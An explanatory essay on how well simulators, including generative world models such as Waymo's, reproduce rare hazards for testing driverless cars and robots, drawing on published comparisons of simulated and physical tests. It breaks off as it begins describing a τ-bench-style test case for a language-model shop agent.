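Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 9 metres to stop. A human driver who takes one second to react travels another 11 metres before braking, and so needs about 20 metres. If the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, braking can make the collision less severe but can't prevent it. At 25 metres, an attentive human would stop in time, so a driverless car that hits the pedestrian has clearly failed. At 15 metres, a human would hit the pedestrian, but a car with fast enough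 reactions would not. Whether a collision at that distance counts as a failure depends on whether the pass criterion requires the car to do as well as a human or as well as its own reactions allow.

The differential search that Lee and colleagues used for aircraft could be adapted to this comparison. The model of an attentive driver would take the place of the older system, and the algorithm would look for likely scenarios in which the tested car crashes and the driver model doesn't. This would exclude crashes that the driver model couldn't avoid either, without requiring the other road users to behave well.

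The result would still depend on when the comparison begins. A careful driver who saw the parked van might have slowed to 20 mph before anyone appeared. At that speed, with the same reaction time and braking, the car stops in just under 15 metres. If the human model takes over only when the pedestrian becomes visible, at the speed the driverless car had chosen, it will hit the pedestrian too. The crash will then be classed as unavoidable, even though a careful driver would have avoided it.

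## Why an unusual scene is hard to recreate in a simulator

A search program can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. If simulated animals always move at a constant height, the search cannot reveal that the car misjudges the distance of an animal that bounces. Developers have thousands of recordings to copy when they simulate a common event, such as another car cutting in, but they may have none of an ostrich on the road at dusk.

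### Appearance and sensors

The simulated ostrich needs the right size and outline from every angle, including from behind, and when it is lying down or half hidden by a fence. Its surface matters too, because feathers, wet fur and painted metal reflect headlights differently. The image should also include the camera's own defects, such as noise in poor light and motion blur, because a crisp, well-lit ostrich makes the test easier than a real encounter.

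Many driverless cars also carry lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance, and radar, which uses radio waves to measure both distance and speed. The simulator needs a separate model of the bird for each sensor. A surface that looks solid in a photograph may reflect laser light weakly, and the radar picks up several speeds from a single animal because its legs swing as it moves. The simulated sensor outputs must also be consistent. If the camera image puts the bird at 30 metres and the lidar puts it at 36, the test result may depend on how the software resolves a contradiction that a real ostrich would not cause.

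Even a carefully checked sensor model can make a test too easy. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used a model that Waymo had compared with recorded sensor data. It reproduces the sensors' range, field of view and delays, but it is based on their average performance. Suppose a car takes 0.4 seconds on average to detect a dark animal, but 1.5 seconds one time in twenty. At 25 mph, it travels about 12 metres further before a slow detection than before an average one, and the slow detections may be the only ones that end in a collision.

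### Volvo's trouble with kangaroos

A simulated animal can look right and still be a poor test if it moves wrongly. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), Volvo designed its large-animal detection with moose in mind, and the software struggled to detect kangaroos in tests in Australia. In 2015 a Volvo team had gone to the Australian Capital Territory to film how kangaroos behave at the roadside. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that a kangaroo in mid-air looks further away, then closer when it lands. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) attributes this to the system's use of the ground as a reference point.

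The geometry is simple. On a flat road, a camera can estimate an animal's distance from how far below the horizon its feet appear. If the camera is h metres above the road, and the feet are z metres above it at a true distance d, the estimate is

d × h / (h − z).

With a camera 1.4 metres up and a kangaroo 30 metres away, a half-metre hop raises the distance estimate to about 47 metres. The estimate returns to 30 metres when the animal lands, so the kangaroo seems to jump about 17 metres away and back with every hop.

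The Drive suggests that tests with moose had hidden this weakness because moose stay roughly level with the ground as they move. A simulated kangaroo with perfect fur and proportions would also have hidden the weakness if it slid along the road instead of hopping. A simulator that supplied the animal's true distance, instead of making the software estimate it, would have done the same.

These press accounts relay an engineer's remarks and give no measurements. The Truth About Cars also reports that Volvo's system used radar to measure distance, which a hop should not upset in this way. The camera's estimate may have interfered with how the car combined the two sensors, but none of the accounts explains why radar didn't prevent the problem. Still, the case illustrates that the details a simulator must get right depend on the car. The exact height of a hop matters a great deal if the software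 assumes that animals touch the ground, and testers who don't know about that assumption have no reason to animate the hop carefully.

### Reactions and road grip

The simulated animal also has to react to the car. A real ostrich might freeze, run along the road ahead of the car, or turn back across its path. A tester can simulate all three, but would have to guess how likely each one is.

Other drivers react as well, and simulated drivers often react unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. In the real crashes, vehicles slowed more and more sharply as the collision approached, while vehicles from two existing generators, LD-scene and Strive, mostly kept accelerating. Engineers who tuned a car against those generators would be preparing it for drivers who don't try to avoid a crash.

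Road grip is easy to forget because a camera image doesn't directly show it. The car that could stop from 25 mph in about 9 metres would need about 62 metres if ice limited its braking to 1 metre per second squared. If the simulator adds snow to the image but leaves the tyres' grip unchanged, a car that would slide into the ostrich on a real road will pass the test.

A tester doesn't need all of this detail in every run. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend using several layers of simulation. A tester can use a fast, simple simulator to check whether the car leaves room for the van behind it, and a slower, more detailed one to check whether the software recognises the bird. They also want evidence that each simulator is accurate in the respects that matter to the safety argument.

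### Hand-built worlds and replayed logs

Testers have four main ways to build the scene: by hand in a game engine, by replaying a log, by reconstructing a recording in three dimensions, or with a generative model.

In a game engine, artists model the road and the ostrich, an animator gives the bird a gait, and a programmer writes rules for its behaviour. The tester knows exactly where everything is and can rerun the same moment with the car acting differently. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (Feng and Ao, 2026) cites two studies that did this in CARLA, an open driving simulator.

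Someone has to build everything in a simulated scene. Developers can justify spending months on a pedestrian that will appear in thousands of tests, but hardly on an ostrich that will appear in a few. They may therefore reuse the skeleton of another model and guess how an ostrich behaves. If the ostrich walks like the simulated pedestrians, the car might stop only because it misclassifies it as a pedestrian.

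A log replay avoids this problem, because the sensor data come from a real animal. But testers need to have recorded such an event and found it in the logs, and the recording shows the scene only from where the car was. If the new software steers the car along a different path, the recorded images no longer match the car's position.

The other road users also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo handled this when estimating what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. The company first simulated its own car alone, then checked whether the car's new positions overlapped with anyone else's recorded positions. If the vehicle behind overlapped with the simulated car, Waymo simulated that driver's response too. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains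 that the company infers such responses from a model of normal human behaviour, which it was still researching.

This check catches false collisions but can miss false passes, such as the one where the ostrich runs off at the recorded time. A car that stops early never overlaps with the bird, so the check gives no reason to simulate the bird's response.

### Rebuilding fatal crashes from police reports

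When no sensor recording exists, testers can work from other records. Scanlon and colleagues identified 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, of which 72 met their conditions, including a speed limit of at most 45 mph and a usable map of the road. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed the vehicles' paths and speeds from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any available data recorders.

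Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. A car that keeps to the speed limit arrives later than a speeding driver and can miss the crash by luck. To make the test fair, they calculated where the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and timed the simulated car to reach that point when the other vehicle did. They started the simulated car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.

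In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, were unchanged. Among the four less severe crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one and from 11% to 0.7% in another.

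The perfect score in the first group's 52 simulations is weak evidence about mistakes that only software makes. In one example from Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), a driver sped through a red light. Software that obeys speed limits and traffic lights avoids that crash by driving normally. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study crashes caused by mistakes unique to software.

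The reconstructions also leave out much of what can make a crash hard to avoid. All of them have dry roads, and most other traffic is missing, so passing vehicles don't block the car's view. But the second vehicle never brakes or swerves, which generally makes the test harder. When the researchers weren't sure when a light turned amber, they tried timings half a second apart and counted the worst result. Otherwise they ran only one version of each crash, although police reports leave speeds and positions uncertain too.

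Waymo later compared its software with NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, using the crashes in which its car had to respond, except rear-end crashes. NIEON started from the speed and position the software had chosen before the conflict, so the comparison measured only how well each reacted once the danger appeared.

Basing simulations on crash records ensures that something like the simulated event really happened. But fatal crashes show what human drivers fail to handle, so the records would rarely include a stationary ostrich that most people would drive around but that might confuse the software.

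### Reconstructing a recorded scene in three dimensions

A three-dimensional reconstruction lets testers move the camera away from the recorded path. In Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. It adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until pictures rendered from them match the recorded images. Testers can then render the same street from, for example, half a metre to the left.

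The pictures get worse as the car moves further from the original path, because the recording contains no information about surfaces the cameras didn't capture. Waymo, which has an interest in the comparison, gives this as a reason for using a generative model instead, but the limitation follows from how the method works. The problem is worse for rare objects. Developers can combine many drives along the same street to fill in the back of a building, but a car that passed an ostrich once may have recorded only the bird's left side and a few seconds of its gait.

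*Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) describes a system that combines reconstruction with generation. The reconstructed geometry limits how much the generator drifts, and the generator fills in regions that the reconstruction lacks. This is sensible for an ordinary street, but if the recording contains no ostrich, the generator has to produce the whole bird, and the reconstruction constrains only the road it stands on.

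### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its generative world model in February 2026. The model produces each moment of a scene from the preceding ones and from the car's actions. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that was trained on a broad range of video and generates interactive environments. Waymo trained it further to generate camera and lidar data for its own cars.

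Lidar data are harder to generate than video, because an ordinary video of an elephant contains no laser measurements. Waymo says its extra training transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into three-dimensional lidar output. It doesn't explain how, but the model presumably learned how video and lidar correspond from drives in which the fleet recorded both, and applies this to animals the fleet has never encountered.

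Generating lidar is still fairly unusual. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most generative world models work mainly with images, although production systems routinely combine cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar points are irregularly spaced, and *GEM* (2026) reports that some networks spend about 90% of their running time organising them, and that an alternative format loses quality to rounding errors. Zhou and colleagues mention Genesis, a 2025 system that generates images and lidar from a shared representation to keep them consistent, but add that broader validation of such models was still under way.

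Engineers control the Waymo model in three ways:

- Driving action control sets how the simulated car moves, so engineers can ask whether it could safely have gone ahead where it really gave way.
- Scene layout control changes the roads, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- Language control changes the weather or time of day, or creates an entire scene from a written description.

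In principle, an engineer could ask the simulator for a country road at dusk with an ostrich on it, place a van behind the car, and let the driving software respond.

Waymo's demonstrations include an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, a car-sized tumbleweed, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Visitors to the company's page can rotate the generated lidar points for the elephant. In another demonstration, the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way in a simulation that begins with a real event and then switches to generated sensor data.

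One scene shows a street lined with palm trees under snow. Waymo doesn't describe how the simulator sets the tyres' grip on the snow, so the scene could be a good test of recognition but a poor test of braking.

The model can also convert video from a dashcam or phone into a simulation with several camera views and lidar. Waymo's examples come from Norway, Utah and Death Valley. The company claims that using actual footage gives the highest degree of realism, which seems fair for whatever the dashcam filmed. But a forward-facing dashcam records nothing to the side or behind, so the model has to generate those views and all of the lidar data.

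Long scenes are also hard to simulate because quality is harder to maintain the longer a simulation runs. Waymo says a more efficient variant of its model can simulate longer scenes while remaining realistic. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2026, still has this problem. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. According to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), objects can still change position or appearance after long exploration or complicated edits, and complex physical interactions remain a research problem. It is unclear whether Waymo will adopt Genie 4.

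### What developers have measured

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo published videos and interactive views but did not report how accurate the generated lidar is, how often objects change shape, or whether its driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one. No technical paper on the model appears to have followed.

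Some of these checks would be easy for ordinary driving. Waymo could give the model only the front-camera video from a recorded drive, then compare the lidar it generates with the lidar the car recorded.

*PhysWAM* (2026) makes a related comparison between a model's forecasts of driving scenes and later lidar measurements. The forecast distances differed from the measured ones by 17.5% on average after two seconds and 23.2% after four. At 30 metres, an error of 23.2% is about 7 metres. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the model has to predict what other road users will do. The paper also lists errors of 29.7% to 42.2% after four seconds for other systems on a different dataset.

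Feng and Ao tested whether the scenes generated by five published driving world models respond correctly when the car changes speed. A recording normally shows only the view at the speed the car drove. But a car driving half as fast would take two seconds to get where the real car was after one, so the researchers could use the real car's image and lidar data from one second to check the scene generated for the slower car at two seconds. This works only for things that don't move, such as parked cars.

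Their measure, the scene response, is

α = Σ (Δg Δd) / Σ (Δd)<sup>2</sup>,

where Δd is the real change in a point's distance when the car follows a different plan, and Δg is the change in the generated video. If the video changes as much as the real scene, α is 1. If the plan makes no difference, α is 0. Suppose the recorded car approaches to within 8 metres of a parked van, and at half speed it would have been 14 metres away. The real change is 6 metres. If the generated video shows a change of only 1.5 metres, α is 0.25.

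At half speed, none of the five models scored above 0.23. Real video scored 0.64 to 0.73 instead of 1, because the program that estimates distances from images compresses those distances. The best model therefore reproduced about a third of the measurable change. Feng and Ao also tested a sideways shift of 54 centimetres, using the second lens of a stereo camera to show the correct view. Again, no model scored above 0.23, while real video scored 0.99.

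In a braking test, this fault could produce a false failure, because the parked van would keep approaching almost as if the car had not slowed down. A common score for world models checks whether the camera seems to follow the planned path, but it can't detect this fault because it first rescales the path, which removes the difference between full and half speed.

The models mainly continued whatever the preceding frames showed. When Feng and Ao gave one of them, DrivingWorld, real frames from the half-speed drive, its response rose from 0.19 to 0.61, and it stayed there when they also gave the model the wrong speed. They got better results without retraining by shifting frames geometrically to the planned camera positions and letting the generator fill the gaps.

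Waymo's model was not tested and may not share the fault, though its driving action control depends on getting this right. A good score would not be enough either. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) cautions that the quality of generated or reconstructed scenes does not by itself show that a model has learned what matters for driving decisions.

### When no recording exists to check the scene

Checking a simulation against reality requires records of real events, which often exist for common traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports that simulated traffic at one roundabout had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, a figure based on police reports from 2016 to 2020. Nobody has a comparable record for rare events such as a car encountering an ostrich.

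The lack of recordings causes two problems. The generator had few examples to learn from, so data constrain it least in the rare scenes testers most want it to produce. Testers also have nothing to check the result against. If they had enough recordings of ostriches to check a generated ostrich thoroughly, they could replay or reconstruct those recordings and would need the generator much less.

Developers such as Waymo reply that broad video training supplies the missing knowledge. Elephants are extremely rare on the roads where Waymo drives, but they are probably common in the videos Genie 3 learned from. This reply is good for an elephant's shape, colour and walk, but weaker for how its skin reflects laser pulses, which ordinary video doesn't record, and for what it does when a car stops five metres away. People also choose what to film, so a model may learn more about elephants that charge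 at cars than about elephants that wander off.

Testers could partly check this reply. Waymo could park a car near an elephant at a zoo and compare the real lidar data with the generated data. It could also test the model on unusual animals that its cars have encountered but that were not in the training data. If the model did well on twenty of them, testers could reasonably trust it more on the twenty-first. An animal's reaction to a moving car would still be hard to check, because staging it is dangerous.

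If a company trains its generator and its driving software on the same footage, both may contain the same errors about what an elephant looks like. The software would then recognise generated elephants more easily than real ones.

A failure in a generated scene is more informative than a pass. When the car fails, engineers can judge whether the scene is plausible and search for the fault in the software. If it passes a scene with an elephant, for example, they don't know whether it can cope with real elephants or only with the ones this model generates.

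### Deciding what to simulate

Language control makes it easy to add an ostrich to a simulated scene, but someone still has to think of adding one. Koopman's objection that even a perfect simulator doesn't determine which events matter therefore still applies. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that billions of simulated miles can miss whole kinds of situation if the test plan leaves them out.

They also argue that discovering rare events takes as many road miles with simulation as without it. But ordinary cars with human drivers can do much of the data collection, since developers can test the software later in simulation.

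Dashcam videos are a useful source of scenes to convert for a simulator because ordinary drivers cover far more road than any robotaxi fleet. A driver in Norway may film something that no engineer in California would have thought of. But people share clips that look strange to them, and the pedestrians in yellow clothing whom an early perception system had trouble detecting would have looked too ordinary to upload. Like other curated collections, shared clips also can't be used to estimate how often an event happens.

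Testers could instead let the model generate scenes at random and run the driving software through all of them. They would not have to name each object, but the mixture of scenes would depend on the training videos rather than on the traffic the car will meet, so it might include thousands of scenes with elephants and none with a dry road made slippery by spilled oil.

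## Experiments that compare simulated with physical tests

The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same scenario in simulation and with a real vehicle, then compare the results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls failures that occur only in simulation "false alarms" and describes a simulator that misses real failures as creating "false confidence".

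Suppose testers run 200 scenarios with a real car, which fails 20 of them, and then repeat all 200 in two simulators.

| Outcome | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in both | 4 | 20 |
| Passes in both | 180 | 164 |
| Fails only in simulation | 0 | 16 |
| Fails only in reality | 16 | 0 |
| Overall agreement | 92% | 92% |

Simulator A misses 16 of the 20 real failures. Simulator B finds all 20 but also reports 16 false alarms. Engineers can expose a false alarm by repeating the scenario on a track, which takes some time. They have little reason to repeat a scenario that the car passed in simulation, so a missed failure may stay hidden until it happens on the road.

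Overall agreement hides this difference because most scenarios are passes. A program that declared every scenario a pass would match the real car's results in 90% of scenarios in this example, and in 99.9% if the car failed one scenario in a thousand. The share of real failures that the simulator predicted is a more useful measure. To calculate it, testers have to run physical tests of scenarios that the car passed in simulation, even though many of those tests will seem like a waste of track time.

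### From the simulator to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical tests of a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, pausing partway. The researchers built a detailed copy of a Californian test site in a simulator and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before pausing, and how long the pause lasted.

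A program sampled 1,294 combinations at random. About 2% of the runs were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The researchers then chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. They did 23 track runs in total, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

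| Simulated result | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs that repeated simulated failures were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs that repeated simulated passes were also safe. In one run, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. Simulation was a good way to choose track tests, because random choice would mostly have produced cases that the car handled safely.

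Despite the 93.3% figure, the simulator may have missed more failures than the 26 or so it found. About 1,270 of the simulated cases were passes, and if even one in 30 of them would have failed on the track, the simulator missed about 42 failures. The track runs can't rule this out. The one missed failure was in a case chosen for being close to the boundary, and no case that passed by a wide margin in simulation failed on the track. But the researchers made only five track runs of such cases, and five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

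Repeated track runs also differed widely. In one borderline case, the car's closest approach to the dummy was 3.4 metres in one run and 14.4 metres in another. Some of this variation arose because the equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 at their worst point, on a measure that combines metres and seconds. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

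Studies like this are small because the work is slow. Setting up the scenario took about eight people half a day, and running it about 25 times took another half-day.

### Small cars on indoor tracks

Model cars allow many more comparisons. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three lane-keeping neural networks on a 1:16-scale car and on a simulated copy of it. They distorted the camera images with blur, noise, simulated weather and changes in brightness, which gave 285 combinations of network and distortion. They scored each run from 0 (success) to 15, with higher scores for leaving the track early and not getting back on.

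The score was the same in both settings in 58% of cases, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Many of the matches were probably easy to predict, because the real car completed the track without a failure in only 79 of the 285 cases, and some distortions were severe enough to make the software fail in either setting.

The simulated passes are more informative. Of the 86 configurations that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real car. In 21 of those failures, the car left the track and didn't recover. Changes in brightness were a particular problem. The simulated car completed 18 of the 45 tests that involved them, and the real car completed 7.

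Adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to mislead a network, did more harm in simulation than on the real car. The real car did as badly as the simulated one in 20 of 36 cases, better in 16 and never worse. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts the attack. Because the simulator had underestimated the harm from ordinary image faults, a single figure for its accuracy would not describe either kind of test.

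In the same study, the networks' steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the simulated and physical tests, but the cars' paths differed. A tester who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

Stocco and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which tests that passed in simulation would fail in reality. They ran each network repeatedly on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and measured its uncertainty by how much the steering command varied. Retesting only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have cut the physical tests from 86 to 42 and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the 4 missed failures as 5% of the 86 tests, but they are 16% of the real failures.

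These results are from 2021, and the driving networks are older still. In a successor study, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which part of the simulation causes the mismatches. They compared four set-ups on indoor tracks with obstacles:

- a fully simulated car
- a real model car that received only simulated sensor data
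- a real model car whose real sensor data had virtual objects blended in, known as mixed reality
- a real model car among real obstacles

Unrealistic sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than unrealistic vehicle motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only substitute that reproduced the real system's failures.

This is encouraging for testing rare events, since a tester could blend a virtual ostrich into the view of a real car on an empty track. Mixed reality removes simulation errors in the road, the light and the camera noise, but not in the ostrich, which is the one object that makes the scene an edge case.

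Research on the gap between simulation and reality has grown quickly. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found 235 studies that measure this gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. About three-quarters try to reduce it, mostly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both image similarity and driving behaviour, and even those may not show which discrepancies change a test's result. Researchers can therefore make a simulator's images much more realistic without knowing whether it misses fewer failures.

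Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) regard a simulator as good enough for some purposes but not others. For example, a simulator that is adequate for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing what the car sees.

### Two simulators, or the same one twice

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than testing on a track. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, though agreement doesn't show that either is right. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and generated 400 dangerous scenarios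 in each simulator.

The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the 400 scenarios in PreScan. Only 78 of those failures (34.1%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the other 151 cases, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in the remaining 45 they did but the system detected the pedestrian. Of the 236 failures in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (89.8%) recurred in PreScan. The only conclusion that held in both simulators was that the system did badly at 72 km/h or more.

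The two simulators disagree partly because the search looks for collisions and near misses, where a small difference in how a simulated pedestrian walks can change the result. They would presumably agree more often on ordinary scenes, but testers use search programs to find dangerous ones. Borg and colleagues argue that if a result doesn't carry over to another simulator, it would be too optimistic to expect it to carry over to the real world.

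One response is to run two simulators and prioritize the failures that occur in both. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that a pair of simulators predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone, although it checked the predictions against a digital twin, which is itself a simulation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) develops the same idea and treats agreement as a sign that a result is reliable. This should reduce false alarms, but testers who discard every failure that only one simulator produces might discard real ones. Two simulators can also share an omission. If neither models how a kangaroo hops, for example, both will miss any failure that the hopping causes.

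A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran identical tests in five set-ups using CARLA and BeamNG, two popular open-source simulators. The share of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the requirement. In one example, a car behind a bicycle avoids it on the first run and hits it on the second. In another, the car drives normally on one run but leaves the road and crashes into a building on a later one.

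In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that repeated runs could give different results, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes this kind of flakiness to physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time and don't always finish in the same order. This is a problem for search methods such as adaptive stress testing, which rely on the same random seeds always producing the same run.

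Flakiness also means a single pass is weak evidence. If a car fails a scenario in one run out of ten, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Amini and colleagues found that a search detected between 12 and 888 more failures when it reran each test and kept the worst result than when it ran each test once. They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, which could reduce the number of reruns.

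Chance variation complicates the four-outcome comparison too. If a car fails a scenario half the time both in simulation and in reality, a single run in each will disagree half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. Fremont and colleagues tested two simulated failures on the track, and one was unsafe in two runs and safe in two, which is roughly what such a scenario would produce. A fair comparison needs failure rates from repeated runs in simulation and on the track, and the track runs are expensive.

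### A robot in a generated world

World models let researchers attempt these comparisons with unfamiliar objects. The largest such comparison here is a robotics study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). It uses a version of Google's video generator Veo 2 that the researchers trained further on robot data. Given the first images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and the robot's planned movements, the model generates the images the cameras would record next. The robot's control software, known as a policy, responds to the generated images, so the test is closed-loop.

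The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. In familiar scenes, the predicted success rates correlated with the real ones, and ranking the eight versions by predicted success rate was accurate.

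For unfamiliar scenes, an image-editing model changed the starting picture in one of four ways: adding a coloured cloth to the background, adding a small soft toy as a distraction, adding a large one, or replacing the object to be handled with one absent from the policy's training. The researchers then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulation correctly predicted that toys would affect success least, the background more and a new object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

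That figure appears to rest on four points, one for each kind of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time, so the coefficient is modest evidence on its own. The comparison between policies is a further test, and the predictions did well there for new backgrounds and distractions. They were less useful for new objects, because every policy did badly and there was little difference to predict.

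A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulator predicts the right failures. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 30 points too low. The Veo-based model did underestimate success rates. Underestimating them is safer than overestimating them, but a model that does so on average can still miss individual failures.

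Choromanski and colleagues also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. The robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the researchers staged these scenes with real props. The simulation was useful because it let them find these hazards without endangering anyone. However, they describe real tests only of scenes where the model had predicted unsafe behaviour, so their results don't show how often a robot that behaves safely in simulation would be dangerous in the real world.

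The generated videos also contain physical errors. Contact with small objects is often unrealistic, and in one clip a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. In *WorldGym*, Yang reports a similar pattern for another world model, in which predicted success rates correlate closely with real ones but realistic contact between objects remains difficult to generate.

### How regulators judge simulation evidence

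Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer submits simulated tests as evidence that a car is safe. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, address it with a credibility assessment, and UN guidelines on validating automated driving take much the same approach. The assessor judges whether the simulator is credible for the manufacturer's particular use, rather than certifying it as accurate in general.

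Under the EU rules as adopted in 2022, the manufacturer must explain how it manages the simulation software and its input data, and who is competent to use the software. It must state the simulator's assumptions and limits, and consider the consequences of a wrong simulated result. It must then show that the software calculates correctly, compare its output with physical measurements, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The new UN regulation on automated driving also calls for simulation evidence, which makes the quality of comparisons with physical measurements more important.

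It makes sense to judge a simulator's credibility for a specific purpose, because the small-car simulator understated the effect of brightness and overstated the effect of adversarial images. The assessor can then check each claim separately. If a manufacturer has compared simulated and real braking on dry roads, the assessor can accept simulated tests of dry braking and ask for more evidence before accepting tests on ice. For a scene as rare as an ostrich at dusk, there may be no physical measurements to compare, so the manufacturer has to argue that the simulator's accuracy in other scenes carries over.

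### Agreement where it is least needed

All of these comparisons are limited to scenarios that researchers can stage safely. Fremont and colleagues used a dummy that walked at 1 metre per second, on a site with speeds below 30 mph. They also found a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, but tested none of these on the track because they were harder to stage with their equipment. Stocco and colleagues' track had no other traffic. The unfamiliar objects in the robot trials included a toy elephant and a teacup.

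Testers need simulation most for events too dangerous or too rare to stage, such as a wrong-way driver at motorway speed, but they also have the least evidence that the simulator is right about these events. A simulator that matched track results in all of 500 gentle scenarios might still be wrong about violent ones, where tyres slide and sensors have a fraction of a second to respond.

Dummies and inflatable cars somewhat extend the range of situations that testers can stage physically, and testers can crash model cars cheaply. They can also measure how agreement between simulated and physical tests changes as scenarios become stranger. If a simulator predicts 95% of real failures with familiar objects and 70% with mildly unfamiliar ones, it would be rash to assume that it predicts even 70% of failures involving an ostrich.

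Fleets provide further comparisons, because their cars eventually meet some of the events that nobody would stage. After each event, the developers could simulate the encounter from its opening seconds and check whether the simulated car does what the real one did. They would have to use the simulator as it was before the event, because an engineer who has watched the recording can adjust the simulator until it matches.

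## Tests of language-model agents with simulated users and tools

To test a language-model agent that handles a shop's orders, testers have to simulate the shop's tools and its customers. The tools are fairly easy to simulate, because a program can look up and change invented orders the same way as real ones. The customers are harder, and many edge cases come from something odd that a customer says or wants.

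### A request that contradicts itself

The table shows an invented case in the format that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*. A customer writes, "Please cancel my lamp order, and can you also get it here sooner?"

| Part of the test | Contents | Available to |
|---|---|---|
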